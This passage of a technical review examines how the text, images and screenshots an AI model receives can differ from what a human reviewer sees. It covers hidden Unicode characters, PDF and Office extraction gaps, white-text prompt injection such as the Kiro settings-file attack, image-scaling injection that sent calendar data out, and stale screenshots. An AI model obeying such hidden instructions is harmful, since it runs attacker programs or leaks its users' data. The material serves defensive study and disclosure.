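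Removal is simple and protects the model even if no one checks the text. A one-line filter is enough for tag characters. Deciding which other characters to remove is harder.

Normalization merges the two forms of "Zoë", and a stronger version also turns decorative mathematical letters into plain ones. Neither version merges the Latin and Cyrillic "o" or deletes hidden sentences. Leroy and Davis advise programming languages not to normalize quoted text silently, since its exact characters may matter.

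Escaping replaces a character with a visible code, such as "U+200C" for the non-joiner. It loses no information, which makes it useful for inspecting a suspicious file. Le Chat returned such codes when Li and colleagues uploaded their characters in a text file. A capable model may still decode an escaped message, so the main benefit is that a person can see that something is there.

Marking a character adds a sign on the screen and leaves the text unchanged. Leroy and Davis recommend that the marked character keep its normal effect. If an editor shows a direction control as a symbol but stops applying it, an Arabic sentence meaning "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" can appear to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube.

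### One string for the screen and the model

Whichever methods a harness uses, it should clean the text once and then use the result everywhere:

1. Decode the file and convert it to one normalization form.
2. Remove or reject characters that have no valid role in their position, such as tag characters outside an emoji.
3. Check important names, such as payees and commands, for look-alikes.
4. Save the resulting string, and send that string to both the screen and the model.
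5. Mark any remaining invisible characters on the screen.

If the harness cleans only the copy shown on the screen, the reviewer sees a clean note while the model still reads the hidden sentence. This is worse than no cleaning, because it removes odd spacing or missing-character boxes that might have made the reviewer suspicious. If the harness cleans only the model's copy, the hidden sentence does no harm, but other differences can appear. For example, a crude filter that strips invisible characters from Persian text could leave the word for "update" on the screen and give the model the name "Behrooz". Likewise, if the reviewer sees a cleaned version of a command, the computer must run that version.

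If a string contains direction controls, the approver and the model see its characters in different orders, because the screen applies the controls and the tokenizer does not. The harness has to remove the controls or make them visible. Even without them, a line that mixes Hebrew with program code can appear in a misleading order, so Leroy and Davis recommend that editors arrange each word and symbol of the code separately.

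Character cleaning also does nothing about ordinary letters that the layout of a PDF or web page hides.

### The cost for other scripts and for emoji

A filter that deletes every zero-width character works well on English text but damages text in many other languages. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner, and some Indic scripts use the zero-width joiner, for example in the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka. The joiner also combines several emoji into one, so without it a family emoji splits into separate people. Removing all tag characters does less damage, but it would turn the flag of Scotland into a plain black flag.

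Graves therefore recommends that filters look for the specific patterns of hidden messages rather than block whole categories of characters. Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, propose a more exact rule for version 18.0 of the Unicode Standard. They define a "misplaced" invisible character as one with no reasonable interpretation in its position. Examples are a tag character outside a valid emoji sequence, a variation selector with no suitable character before it, and, in almost all cases, two identical zero-width joiners in a row. Software should show a misplaced character as a missing glyph, the small box that stands for an unknown character.

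This rule would expose a long sentence hidden in tag characters while leaving Persian words and flags intact. It would miss a single variation selector after an ordinary letter, which would not count as misplaced because a later version of Unicode might give that pair a meaning.

Look-alikes have a similar cost. A tool that highlights every letter resembling an English one would mark much of an ordinary Russian or Greek text. Leroy and Davis expect users of such scripts to switch it off, although people who often change keyboards are the most likely to mix alphabets by accident. They recommend comparing whole names instead. The software converts each name to a "skeleton", in which look-alike characters have the same form, and warns about names *a* and *b* if

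*a* ≠ *b* and skeleton(*a*) = skeleton(*b*)

A check that compares the names in a program would give a warning if both the Greek word ΚΑΙ and the Latin letters KAI occurred, but not if only one did. The Rust compiler already makes a comparison of this kind. A payment system could in principle compare a new payee's name with those of existing payees in the same way.

Some people also hide data in text for legitimate reasons. The teachers' tool is one example, and another is C2PA, a standard for recording where content comes from, which stores this record in variation selectors. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) suggest that C2PA's designers may have been thinking of the European Union's requirement to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Constable and Hadley object that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. A filter that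 removed misplaced selectors would delete the record of origin, but exempting C2PA would leave a large space for invisible data.

### Who takes responsibility

The Unicode Consortium formed a group of experts to address the source-code problem. The group's final output was guidance edited by Leroy and Davis, according to the Unicode Consortium (2023). The guidance divides the work among language designers, text editors and checking tools, since none of them can solve the problem alone. Some text editors follow parts of it. For example, Visual Studio Code outlines characters that carry a variation selector, and Notepad shows joiners and direction marks with small symbols.

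Model providers handle tag characters differently. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* treats them as a possible route for prompt injection that application developers should guard against. OpenAI appears to filter them. Google declined to act after the security company FireTail reported the problem in Gemini. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google said the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning the deception of a person. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) says Google's decision leaves responsibility with the user.

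Google's argument is somewhat persuasive when Gemini only writes a reply and a person decides what to do with it. It is weaker when Gemini reads a calendar or inbox for someone, because that person cannot be expected to notice characters their screen does not show. In tests by Aiersilan and colleagues ten months after that report, the Gemini models still followed the hidden request every time.

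## PDFs and web pages whose extracted text differs from the visible page

A file with no unusual characters can still give a person and a model different text. PDFs and web pages contain instructions for drawing a page, and the software that prepares text for a model follows only some of them. Liu and Ming call a PDF "split-view" if its visible page and its extracted text have different meanings.

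### Why PDF separates drawing from extraction

A PDF page is mostly a list of drawing commands, such as one that places code 82 from a certain font at a certain spot. The font contains a shape for each code, and a viewer needs nothing more to draw the text.

To extract text from a PDF, a program must determine which character each code represents. It first looks for a table in the font that maps codes to characters. If there is no table, it tries the names of the shapes, and if that fails, it treats the code itself as a character number. The table doesn't have to match the shapes, so code 82 can draw an "R" on the page but be extracted as an "A". An author can also attach replacement text to a whole passage.

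Because both features serve search and accessibility, Liu and Ming do not call the separation a defect of PDF. The standard is older than language models, and its designers had no reason to guarantee that the text a program extracts would match the page a person had checked.

### Four families of gaps

Liu and Ming searched for mismatches systematically, starting from a machine-readable version of the standard. They used a language model to suggest places where two programs might reasonably differ, then generated test files for 532 groups of variants. In 154 groups, at least two programs produced different pictures or text, and the text differed in 72 of these. After merging those with a common cause and checking each one, they were left with 25 gaps in four families.

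| Family | Gaps | What a person sees | What the extractor may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced text | 3 | "SAFE" | "FRAUD" |
| Hidden text | 11 | An ordinary page | The page plus text that is transparent, covered, tiny or off the page |
| Changed reading order | 3 | A B C D E F | A C E B D F |
| Font decoding | 8 | "ABC" | "CAB", or unrelated Chinese characters |

In the font-decoding family, the file omits information that isn't needed to display the page. The page looks normal, but each extractor fills in the missing information differently.

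Only one of the families hides anything. In the other three, a filter that looks for invisible text has nothing to remove.

### A page with nothing hidden

The reading-order family is the clearest example. Suppose a flour mill sends out a recall notice that prints a batch code across three rows:

| | |
|---|---|
| 47 | K |
| 12 | R |
| 90 | T |

A baker reads the code as 47 K 12 R 90 T. If the file stores the left column first, an extractor that follows that order returns 47 12 90 K R T. Every character is correct and visible, but a model that compares the extracted code with the bakery's stock list would find no match and might report that the flour is safe.

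In symbols, with *V(D)* again for the visible claims, *Xₑ(D)* for the extracted ones and *M* for those that matter to the task, Liu and Ming's two conditions for a match are

soundness: *Xₑ(D)* ∩ *M* ⊆ *V(D)*

completeness: *V(D)* ∩ *M* ⊆ *Xₑ(D)*

The extraction must be sound, adding nothing material, and complete, omitting nothing material. The scrambled batch code breaks both rules because the extraction contains a false code and lacks the true one. A hidden paragraph may break only soundness, and a lost footnote may break only completeness. Liu and Ming apply the same test to the model's answer, since a model may receive a false claim and still warn the user about it.

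Eight of the 16 programs tested returned the wrong order for the two-column page. The usual fix is to rebuild the order from the shapes' positions, but a crude version can also fail. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a study of Microsoft Office files, Li (2026) built a slide with three text boxes in a row that read "Contractor indemnifies Client". The boxes' vertical positions differed by far less than a pixel, but a program that sorted them strictly from top to bottom returned "Client indemnifies Contractor", which reverses who has to pay. Grouping boxes into rows by their vertical overlap, as a human reader does, avoids this error.

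### How often the gaps reached a model's answer

Ten of the 16 programs can both draw a page and extract its text, so Liu and Ming could compare each program's text with the page it drew. The two differed in all ten programs, from 9 of the 25 gaps in Adobe Acrobat to 22 in PDFium. The other six only produce text for later processing, and each passed along 10 to 20 of the gaps.

The researchers then sent files to seven commercial services through their official APIs in March 2026. In some prompts they asked for a summary of a short news article, and in others for a short answer from a document. In one file, the review code was LARK-27 on the visible page and LARK-27XQ9 in the extracted text. A service counted as exposed to a gap if it repeated the false claim in at least one of ten calls. Gemini 3 was exposed to 12 gaps and GPT-5.4 to 21, with the other five services in between.

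One success in ten is a lenient threshold, but a stricter one would change little, because 161 of the 169 combinations of gap, task and service that succeeded at least once did so at least eight times in ten.

As a control, Liu and Ming removed the gap from each of the 36 files, kept the visible text and the prompt, and sent each file to all seven services five times. None of these 1,260 runs produced the false claim, so the models were not inventing it. The counts of 12 to 21 measure how many kinds of specially built file can mislead a service, not how often ordinary PDFs do.

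Liu and Ming reported the problem to all seven vendors before submitting their work. By then, two had confirmed receipt or responded, and other reports were under review, unanswered or redirected to product teams.

### Why the ingestion software matters more than the model's name

Ingestion software is all the software between the uploaded file and the model's context. It varies between ways of accessing the same model, and so does the number of exposed gaps between the visible page and the extracted text.

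| Model | Official API | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 through Microsoft's Azure, 19 in web chat |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 through Amazon's Bedrock, 19 in web chat |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 in web chat, for one-page files |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in ability, but all three were exposed to the same 15 gaps through Anthropic's API. Running a model locally doesn't avoid the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for doing so, put the wrong text into the context for 16 and 17 gaps respectively. The programs avoided the attached replacement text only because their extractors don't support that feature.

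Li's experiment is stronger evidence because it holds the model fixed. One test file was a budget spreadsheet whose total was stored as 1,000,000 but formatted to display in thousands, so Excel showed $1,000. A common extractor returned 1,000,000. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the text extracted from this file and three other misleading ones. All three models gave the wrong answer in all ten trials for each file, but were right every time with text from clean versions. Opus 5.5 checked the spreadsheet's total against the individual items, but the extractor had returned those unscaled too, so they added up to the total.

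These mismatches can occur without an attacker. Li examined 2,229 real Office files and found number formats that materially change a value in 7% of the spreadsheets. Footers appeared in 56% of the Word documents, and several extractors skip them. In one of Li's test files, a manual's footer listed a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi, but a model that received only the body text answered that the document did not give one.

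The model matters when it can choose how to inspect a file. In October 2026 Li tested five misleading files on chat assistants and coding agents. Gemini's chat was misled in every trial, but Google's coding agent Antigravity was misled in only 22%. Claude was misled in 80% of trials in chat and 24% in Claude Code. The two coding agents did better because they unpacked the file and examined its parts instead of relying on a standard extraction. In the document application Notion, where users can pick a model, two models were misled every time. Grok 4.6 was never misled, because it also had the page rendered and read as an image. Knowing which model is in use therefore helps a user little in predicting how a fixed upload service will read a file, and somewhat more with an agent that picks its own tools.

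### What filters catch

The obvious defence is to remove hidden text before it reaches the model. OpenDataLoader, a PDF converter with built-in safety filters, blocked text in near-invisible sizes and on switched-off layers, but still let through 11 of Liu and Ming's 25 gaps. Kimi K2.6's service largely dropped hidden paragraphs, but most of the same techniques still worked against it when they added only a few characters, as in LARK-27XQ9.

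Another kind of filter searches the extracted text for instructions. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that extraction removes the evidence that text was hidden, because plain text does not preserve the PDF's positions, colours and layers. They generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions, and found that PromptGuard, a model trained to recognise prompt injection, missed many of them when it received only the text. A detector that also used the drawing commands correctly classified 95.9% of a test set split evenly between files with hidden instructions and harmless files altered in similar ways.

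That result comes from generated files, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that it carries over to real files or to new hiding methods. A simpler detector based only on word frequencies scored perfectly on the same task, but further checks showed that it relied on accidental clues in how the files were made.

Even a perfect detector of hidden instructions would not help with the spreadsheet, the batch code or the review code, because these files contain no instructions.

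### Reading the page as an image

If a service gives the model an image of each page, the model starts from the same drawing as the person. Text that the viewer never draws cannot reach the model. The model does not use font tables or replacement text, and it has to work out the reading order from the layout.

Gemini's web chat seems to have worked this way with short files, which would explain why it was exposed to none of the gaps while the API was exposed to 12. Liu and Ming then put harmless filler pages in front of the test page. The chat was still exposed to none of the gaps when the file had 40 or 80 pages in total, but at 120 pages it was exposed to 21, including all the replaced and hidden text, and users got no sign that anything had changed.

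The likely reason is cost, since drawing and reading every page becomes more expensive as a document gets longer. Li estimates that extracting text from Office files is about a hundred times cheaper. Google's rule is unknown, and the tests show only that the behaviour changed between 80 and 120 pages. The switch removes the protection from long documents, which people are most likely to hand to a model without reading closely. To keep the protection, the service would have to read every page as an image regardless of length. Otherwise, it could at least tell the user that it had switched to extracted text.

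Giving a model a picture of the page also doesn't guarantee that it notices the same things as a person. Murray (2025) found in *PhantomLint* that an optical character recognition (OCR) program, which reads text from images, could pick out letters in a white almost identical to the white of the page. Murray had to blur low-contrast areas to bring the program closer to human sight. Services may also resize the picture before the model receives it, which can create other mismatches.

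### Scanning the file or comparing the two views

Liu and Ming built a scanner that looks for structures that can make a PDF's extracted text differ from the visible page, without rendering the page. It took less than 0.3 seconds per PDF on average, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering the pages and running OCR. Its rules responded to all 25 test files, but this is weak evidence that it would catch new tricks, because Liu and Ming wrote each rule for a difference they already knew about.

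The scanner's false alarm rate varies by type of document. In 5,000 PDFs from the web, each family of rules flagged between 0.24% and 1.53% of files. In 4,722 academic papers, the font-decoding rules flagged 6.81%, or about 320 papers, and rated every finding "high confidence". This rating means that the structure closely matches a known gap or directly changes the extracted text, not that the paper is malicious or that a model would get anything wrong. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the work, objected that the rules are rigid and offer no way to trade missed attacks against false alarms.

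As a longer-term defence, Liu and Ming propose comparing the two views directly, but they have not built such a check. It could work like this:

1. Draw each page and read the text from the picture.
2. Extract the text with the same software that supplies the model.
3. Compare the results, including the order of the words.
4. If they differ in something that matters to the task, show the reviewer both versions.

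The choice of software in step 2 matters because one extractor may garble a file that another handles well. Users of a commercial service usually can't see which extractor it runs. Liu and Ming found that a four-page test file gave a different result in each of the 16 programs they tested. Auditors could use such a file to narrow down what a service does, though probably not to identify the exact program.

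Existing tools do parts of this plan. Murray's PhantomLint compares the extracted text of PDFs and web pages with OCR of the same spot on the page. Its false alarm rate was low, about 0.092% in a study of 3,402 documents, largely because it checks only passages that resemble common hidden instructions, such as demands for a positive review. It also looks only for words that appear in the extracted text but not in the picture. It would therefore miss the batch code, where no word is missing, and the safety limit in the footer, which is missing from the extracted text.

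Li's tool Prism covers more kinds of mismatch, but in Office files. It uses the file format's display rules to work out what Word or Excel would show, which takes about half a millisecond. If the rules don't determine the layout, Prism renders the document in two programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 21% of Word documents need this slower step, for an average of about 2.5 seconds per document. Nearly all presentations need it.

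When Li used Prism to check another extractor's output, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. Some of the flagged files did contain text outside the visible slide. If one document in 1,000 were malicious and the check caught it, a 2.6% rate would mean about 26 false alarms for each real one. A company could accept this for contracts and large invoices, but if it checked every email attachment, people would probably get used to the warnings and stop reading them.

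Li kept the false-alarm rate down by ignoring differences in the order of whole lines, because people often add text boxes to harmless slides out of order. As a result, this mode misses the reversed "Contractor indemnifies Client". A check strict enough to catch every harmful reordering would flag many ordinary files.

Prism's main mode avoids the alarms by giving the model Prism's reconstruction of the visible text instead of the extractor's output. Li tested this on 28 further misleading files with three models. All 84 answers were wrong with ordinary extraction, but the files misled none of the models when Prism supplied the text. This seems better than a warning because the model and the person start from nearly the same text and nobody has to judge an alarm. It still depends on an accurate reconstruction, and Prism's display rules let through text half a point high, which is too small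 for a person to read.

### Web pages

A browser builds a web page from HTML code, style rules and scripts. An agent's input depends on how it reads the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes agents that use screenshots, agents that read the HTML, and agents that read the labels and roles meant for accessibility software. Screenshots closely match what a person sees. An agent that reads the HTML may also receive text that the style rules hide, shrink or move off the screen.

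Murray traces the idea of hiding instructions for language models in this way to March 2023, when a researcher named Riedl added white text to a personal homepage. Microsoft's Bing assistant then returned false information about Riedl. Murray has since found hidden instructions in CVs, theses, blog posts and academic preprints. Most of those in CVs were instructions to recommend the candidate. One preprint contained an instruction for AI reviewers to include a certain phrase, so that its authors could detect machine-written reviews.

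Models can also miss text that every visitor sees. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own websites and asked AI search services about them between September and November 2026. None of the services read content that appears only after a script runs. If a shop's page loads its prices this way, the model misses prices that the customer sees. The service from xAI, which makes Grok, read only the first 0.5 MB of a page and did not tell the user it had stopped there.

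The model may also read an old copy of the page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused fetched pages for later questions, including questions from other users, and their answers could reflect an outdated version for anywhere from 30 minutes to a day or more. Someone who opens the source to check an answer may then see a corrected page that the model never received. Stating the copy's age would be a simple way to alert the reader, but the answers didn't do this.

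### The Kiro case

Hidden text does more damage when the agent can change files. Kiro is AWS's programming environment with a built-in coding agent. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026), from the security company Intezer, describes how a web page could make Kiro run an attacker's program. Nicole Fishbein researched the attack with Eran Segal of Kodem Security, and they tested it only on their own machines.

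The developer in their demonstration asked Kiro to fetch a page of technical documentation and follow its instructions.

| Step | What the developer saw | What the model read or the machine ran |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | A request to open an unfamiliar address, which the developer approved | The fetch, as approved |
| Reading | Ordinary documentation | The documentation plus instructions in white, one-pixel text |
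| Writing | A remark that Kiro had written a file | A new entry in Kiro's settings that named a program to start |
| Reloading | Nothing, or a pop-up that asked for approval | The program started, whatever the developer answered |
| Afterwards | Nothing | The program sent out the names of the computer and user every ten seconds |

The settings file lists the outside tools that Kiro can use through the Model Context Protocol and the command that starts each one. Kiro reloaded the file whenever it changed and ran the commands in it, so writing a command to the file was enough to run it. Kiro normally asked for approval before running a command, but not before writing to this file.

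The later pop-up did not help because the reload didn't wait for an answer. A developer who refused would have had good reason to think the change was blocked, but the program was already running. The attack sometimes failed because the model summarised the page and ignored the hidden part, but Fishbein reports success within one or two attempts.

AWS had already tried to fix this weakness once. In July 2025, Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reported that the agent could add entries to the same settings file. According to The Hacker News, AWS responded with an approval prompt, but it appeared only in Kiro's Supervised mode, and most users would have been in Autopilot, the default.

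Supervised mode is also a poor place for such a check. AWS's *Privacy and security* explains that in this mode the agent writes changes to disk as it works, and the developer accepts or rejects them at the end of the turn. Rejecting them restores the old files, which is fine for ordinary code because it does nothing until someone runs it. But if changing a file immediately starts a program, the change has already had its effect by the time the developer sees it.

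Fishbein and Segal reported their attack on 11 February 2026, and AWS told them on 3 April that it had released a fix. They confirmed that version 0.11.130 blocks the attack. Kiro now treats the settings file as a protected path and, in both modes, writes to it only after the developer approves. According to The Hacker News, Intezer reported no real attacks that used the flaw.

A list of protected files protects only the files on it. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* described a similar flaw in another settings file, whose commands could run when a developer opened a folder. That file is now protected too. Kiro 1.0 goes further. According to AWS's *Capability-based permissions*, an agent without special rules must ask before doing anything other than reading files in the project or running commands that only inspect the project's history.

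These repairs match the action to the approval, but the page can still differ from what the model reads. Kiro's model can still receive white text that the developer can't see. Fishbein considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection completely, so it makes sense to put the firmest check on the action. But the developer still has to decide whether to approve it, and a developer who asked for help with documentation and gets a request to change a settings file can't tell from the page where that request came from.

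## Images and screenshots that are altered before the model sees them

Giving a model a picture of a page avoids errors in text extraction, but many services shrink large pictures before the model receives them. The smaller picture can differ in more than size from the original that the person sees.

### Why services shrink images

The main reason is cost. Anthropic's *Vision* explains that Claude models process an image in squares of 28 by 28 pixels and that each square uses one token. An image of *w* by *h* pixels therefore costs

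⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ tokens

where the brackets mean rounding up. Claude 4.7 and later models take up to 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the longer side. For other Claude models, both limits are 1,568. Anthropic shrinks anything larger to the biggest size that fits.

An A4 page scanned at 1,075 by 1,520 pixels takes up 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. A newer model receives it at full size, but an older one receives it shrunk to 924 by 1,307, which may make small print hard to read. A reviewer who has read a footnote in the original can't assume the model could read it too. OpenAI also resizes images, following rules that depend on the model and the chosen level of detail.

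### How resampling changes a picture

Software shrinks an image by resampling, which means computing each new pixel from one or more old ones. The simplest method copies a single old pixel. Other methods blend several, and the common bicubic method combines 16 with unequal weights.

The choice of method can change what the picture shows. A row of 12 pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (255) looks grey if the pixels are too small to see separately.

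| New length | Method | New pixels | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Copy the first of every two | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Black |
| 6 | Average every two | 127.5 six times | Grey |
| 4 | Copy the middle of every three | 255, 0, 255, 0 | Four wide stripes |
| 4 | Average every three | 85, 170, 85, 170 | Four faint wide stripes |

The wide stripes don't exist in the original. They appear because the pattern changes faster than the software samples it. This effect, called aliasing, is common in ordinary photos of roof tiles or woven cloth. Programs also implement the same method differently, so one service may distort an image that another shrinks cleanly.

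### The Trail of Bits demonstration

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes images that look harmless at full size but show a readable instruction when shrunk. In August 2025 the security company demonstrated the attack on Google's command-line tool Gemini CLI, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI product Genspark.

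In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture. The tool had no preview, so the user never saw the smaller version that the model received. The model followed an instruction in that version and used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, which is arguably worse than no preview because users may think they have checked what the model will read.

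The theft also depended on the default configuration for Zapier's server, which Trail of Bits used. It sets `trust=True` in Gemini CLI's settings, so all tool calls run without the user's approval. Otherwise, the user would have had to approve an email with calendar data just after uploading a picture, and might well have become suspicious.

According to the financial news site AllMind AI, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the default configuration, since a user must first turn off the safeguards. By "default", Trail of Bits seems to mean Zapier's setup, while Google seems to mean Gemini CLI's. A user who follows the usual setup for Zapier may not realise that it removes the approval step. Google's answer also doesn't resolve the mismatch between what the user sees and what the model reads. Even without tools, a model could describe a picture falsely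 because of text the user can't see.

The abstract of a follow-up talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), lists largely the same products and extends the concern to audio and other kinds of preprocessing. It is unclear whether Google or Genspark has since changed how its products resize or preview images.

### Text that models read only at small sizes

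Trail of Bits did not report how often its images worked. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, November 2026) measured a related effect. The researchers combined each of 30 written instructions with 10 kinds of textured scene, such as foliage or fabric, to make 300 images. Four models described each image at 512 by 512 pixels and again after it was shrunk. Another model then judged, from each description alone, whether the describing model had recovered the instruction. An image counted as a success only if the model missed the instruction at full size and recovered it from the smaller version.

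| Size after shrinking | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

At the smallest size, the rates were 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash, 57.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60.33% for GPT-4o and 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

The study compares a model's responses to an image at two sizes. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people notice the instruction in the full-size image, and they do not claim that people would miss it. A human reviewer might see the text that the model overlooked.

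The highest rates also require shrinking the picture far more than is normal for its size. Under Anthropic's rule, a 512 by 512 image uses 361 tokens and is not resized. Trail of Bits' demonstration is better evidence that real products are vulnerable, because it relied on those products' own resizing.

Zhao and colleagues also placed the images on web pages and had two agents use the pages. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% for baseline images. It took a related action in only 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% for baseline images. For GPT-4o, related actions rose from 1.67% to 3.67%. With 300 cases, these increases amount to five more actions for Gemini and six more for GPT-4o, which could be chance.

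### Using one image for the person and the model

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes an optional setting that makes the API reject an oversized image and return the largest size that would fit. By default, the API shrinks the image. OpenAI rejects an image only if it remains above 30,000 patches (small squares like Anthropic's) after the usual resizing, so its limit does not prevent shrinking.

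Rejection stops the provider from shrinking the image unseen, but most people won't resize a phone photo themselves, so the application will probably do it. If the application still displays the original, the approver will see a different image from the one the model receives. The application should shrink the image once, then display and send that same copy, as with cleaned text. Anthropic's setting doesn't cover PDF pages, which Anthropic converts to images at a size the developer can't control.

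If a system must shrink an image, Trail of Bits advises showing the user the exact image that the model will receive, even in command-line tools. The preview has to appear at its true pixel size, because a browser that scales it to fit a window resamples it again and may hide the text that the preview should reveal.

A preview can't prevent anything if nobody is watching, for example when an agent collects images from websites overnight, but a saved copy of the image the model received could help someone investigate afterwards. Previews are also slow to check when there are many images. Anthropic accepts up to 600 images in one request and OpenAI up to 1,500, so at three seconds per image, the largest requests would take a person 30 minutes and 75 minutes to check, respectively.

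Software can do part of this checking. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, compares an image with nine smaller versions of it and rejects the image if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the original. It reduced successful attacks from 61.4% to 24.3% of 70 test images. When the researchers adapted their images to evade it, it still reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of 70 harmless images, though with so few the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. It has to examine ten versions of each image, which could be expensive for a service that shrinks images to save money. If an application's developers know the exact size and method the service will use to shrink an image, comparing the original with that one version should be enough.

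Some hidden text will get past any such check, so Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be a rule that text in an image should never start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. When nobody is available to confirm, the harness would have to block the call.

### From the model's image back to the screen

An agent that works from screenshots often specifies clicks by coordinates. These coordinates refer to the image the model received, so if the harness shrank the screenshot, the harness has to convert them back to the original scale.

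Anthropic's older models need a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels reduced to 1,456 by 819. A "Submit" button at (1440, 810) on the screen then appears at about (1092, 614) in the model's image. If the harness clicks at (1092, 614) on the screen without converting the coordinates, it misses the button by 348 pixels horizontally and 196 vertically, and may hit something else. The model chose the right button, and its report to the user would presumably list "Submit" as the button it chose.

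According to Anthropic, coordinates are most often misplaced because an image is within the pixel limit on both sides but uses too many tokens, so the API shrinks it without the developer expecting it. For screenshots from Anthropic's computer-use tools, the API returns an error instead. The harness then has to resize the screenshot itself, so it knows the scale. If it sends only a cropped part of the screen, it also has to add the crop's position to the model's coordinates.

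### Screenshots that are out of date

Even if the coordinates are correct, the screen can change while the model is generating its next action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action in ten desktop tasks, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds in six Android agents.

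The phone call example in the table below comes from Qian and colleagues. The other two are from *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). All three can happen without an attacker.

| Task | What the model's screenshot showed | What was there when the action landed | Result | What to check just before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | A messaging app | An incoming call | The tap answered the call | Which app is in front |
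| Read the Forbes homepage | Ordinary page content | An advertisement that loaded late | The click opened the advertisement | What is at that position |
| Buy a ticket for at most $600 | A price of $500 | A price of $700 | The agent broke the limit | The price |

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on cases like these, and every one failed some of them. Three agents that choose a page element by its identity rather than its position avoided clicking the wrong element. They still failed when the price changed, because the "Buy" button remained the same.

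Outdated screenshots are also common in routine work. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, ran two agents on 100 desktop tasks and found that about 17% of their actions were stale, meaning the action was valid for the screenshot but the screen changed before the action ran. Most of these actions probably did little harm. When Su and colleagues halved the share of stale actions for one agent, its success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, within the variation between runs.

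### Checking the screen before the click

A simple check takes another screenshot just before the click and compares it with the one the model used. Xu's version also compares the lists of open windows. It stopped all 180 actions in tests with visible changes and added less than 0.1 seconds. Comparing pictures can't catch a change that leaves every pixel the same, and in 45 tests with an invisible change to a web page, Xu's version reacted once, by coincidence.

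The check can also raise false alarms. It raised none in Xu's 30 harmless trials, but Su and colleagues tried it on web pages that change constantly, such as live dashboards. There it seemed to lower the larger agent's success rate from 39.5% to 33.3%, because it could not tell a routine refresh from a change that affected the click.

For web pages, Jiang and colleagues instead monitor the page's code and layout while the model decides. If anything relevant changes, the harness cancels the action and tells the user. This prevented every failure in 14 cases, each run ten times, and shortened the period in which a change could go unnoticed from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. Warning the model in its prompt that pages may change had no measurable effect. Monitoring can also stop the agent when a change is harmless, such as a new advertisement.

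Su and colleagues use a small model that watches the screen continuously, judges which changes matter, and can interrupt the main model or cancel its action. Stale actions fell from 17.4% to 8.3% for the larger agent and from 17.2% to 11.8% for the smaller one. On the changing web pages, the larger agent's success rate rose to 44.2%, while the smaller agent's stayed at 34.7%.

Once a check has found a change, the harness can keep the model's original click, update its position, or ask the model again. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, compared these options using a balloon that moves across the screen while the model decides to click on it. At 4 pixels per second, clicks on the old position always missed, while clicks updated to the latest position always hit, with the same response time. Asking the model again can make things worse. At 2 pixels per second, the original click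 hit in all 100 trials, but a restart took so long that every click missed.

Updating the click position is safe only if the intended action is still right. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reverses while the model is deciding, so the agent has to choose a different action. Likewise, if a person has approved a click on "Buy", the harness can reasonably follow the button when it moves, but it needs new approval if the price changes.

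Waiting for approval also makes the screenshot older. If the person takes 20 seconds to answer, Xu's average gap of 6.51 seconds grows to more than 26 seconds. Qian and colleagues warn that delays added to agents for safety give an attacker more time to change the screen. The harness therefore has to run its check after the approval, immediately before the click.

Even then, a short gap remains between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close it by accepting a condition with an action, such as the button's identity and position, and acting only if the condition still holds. Browsers do not yet offer this to agents.

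## Tool descriptions that users see in part or approve only once

A person may approve a tool after seeing only part of its description. That approval may stay in force for months, and the description can change during that time.

### How the Model Context Protocol delivers tools

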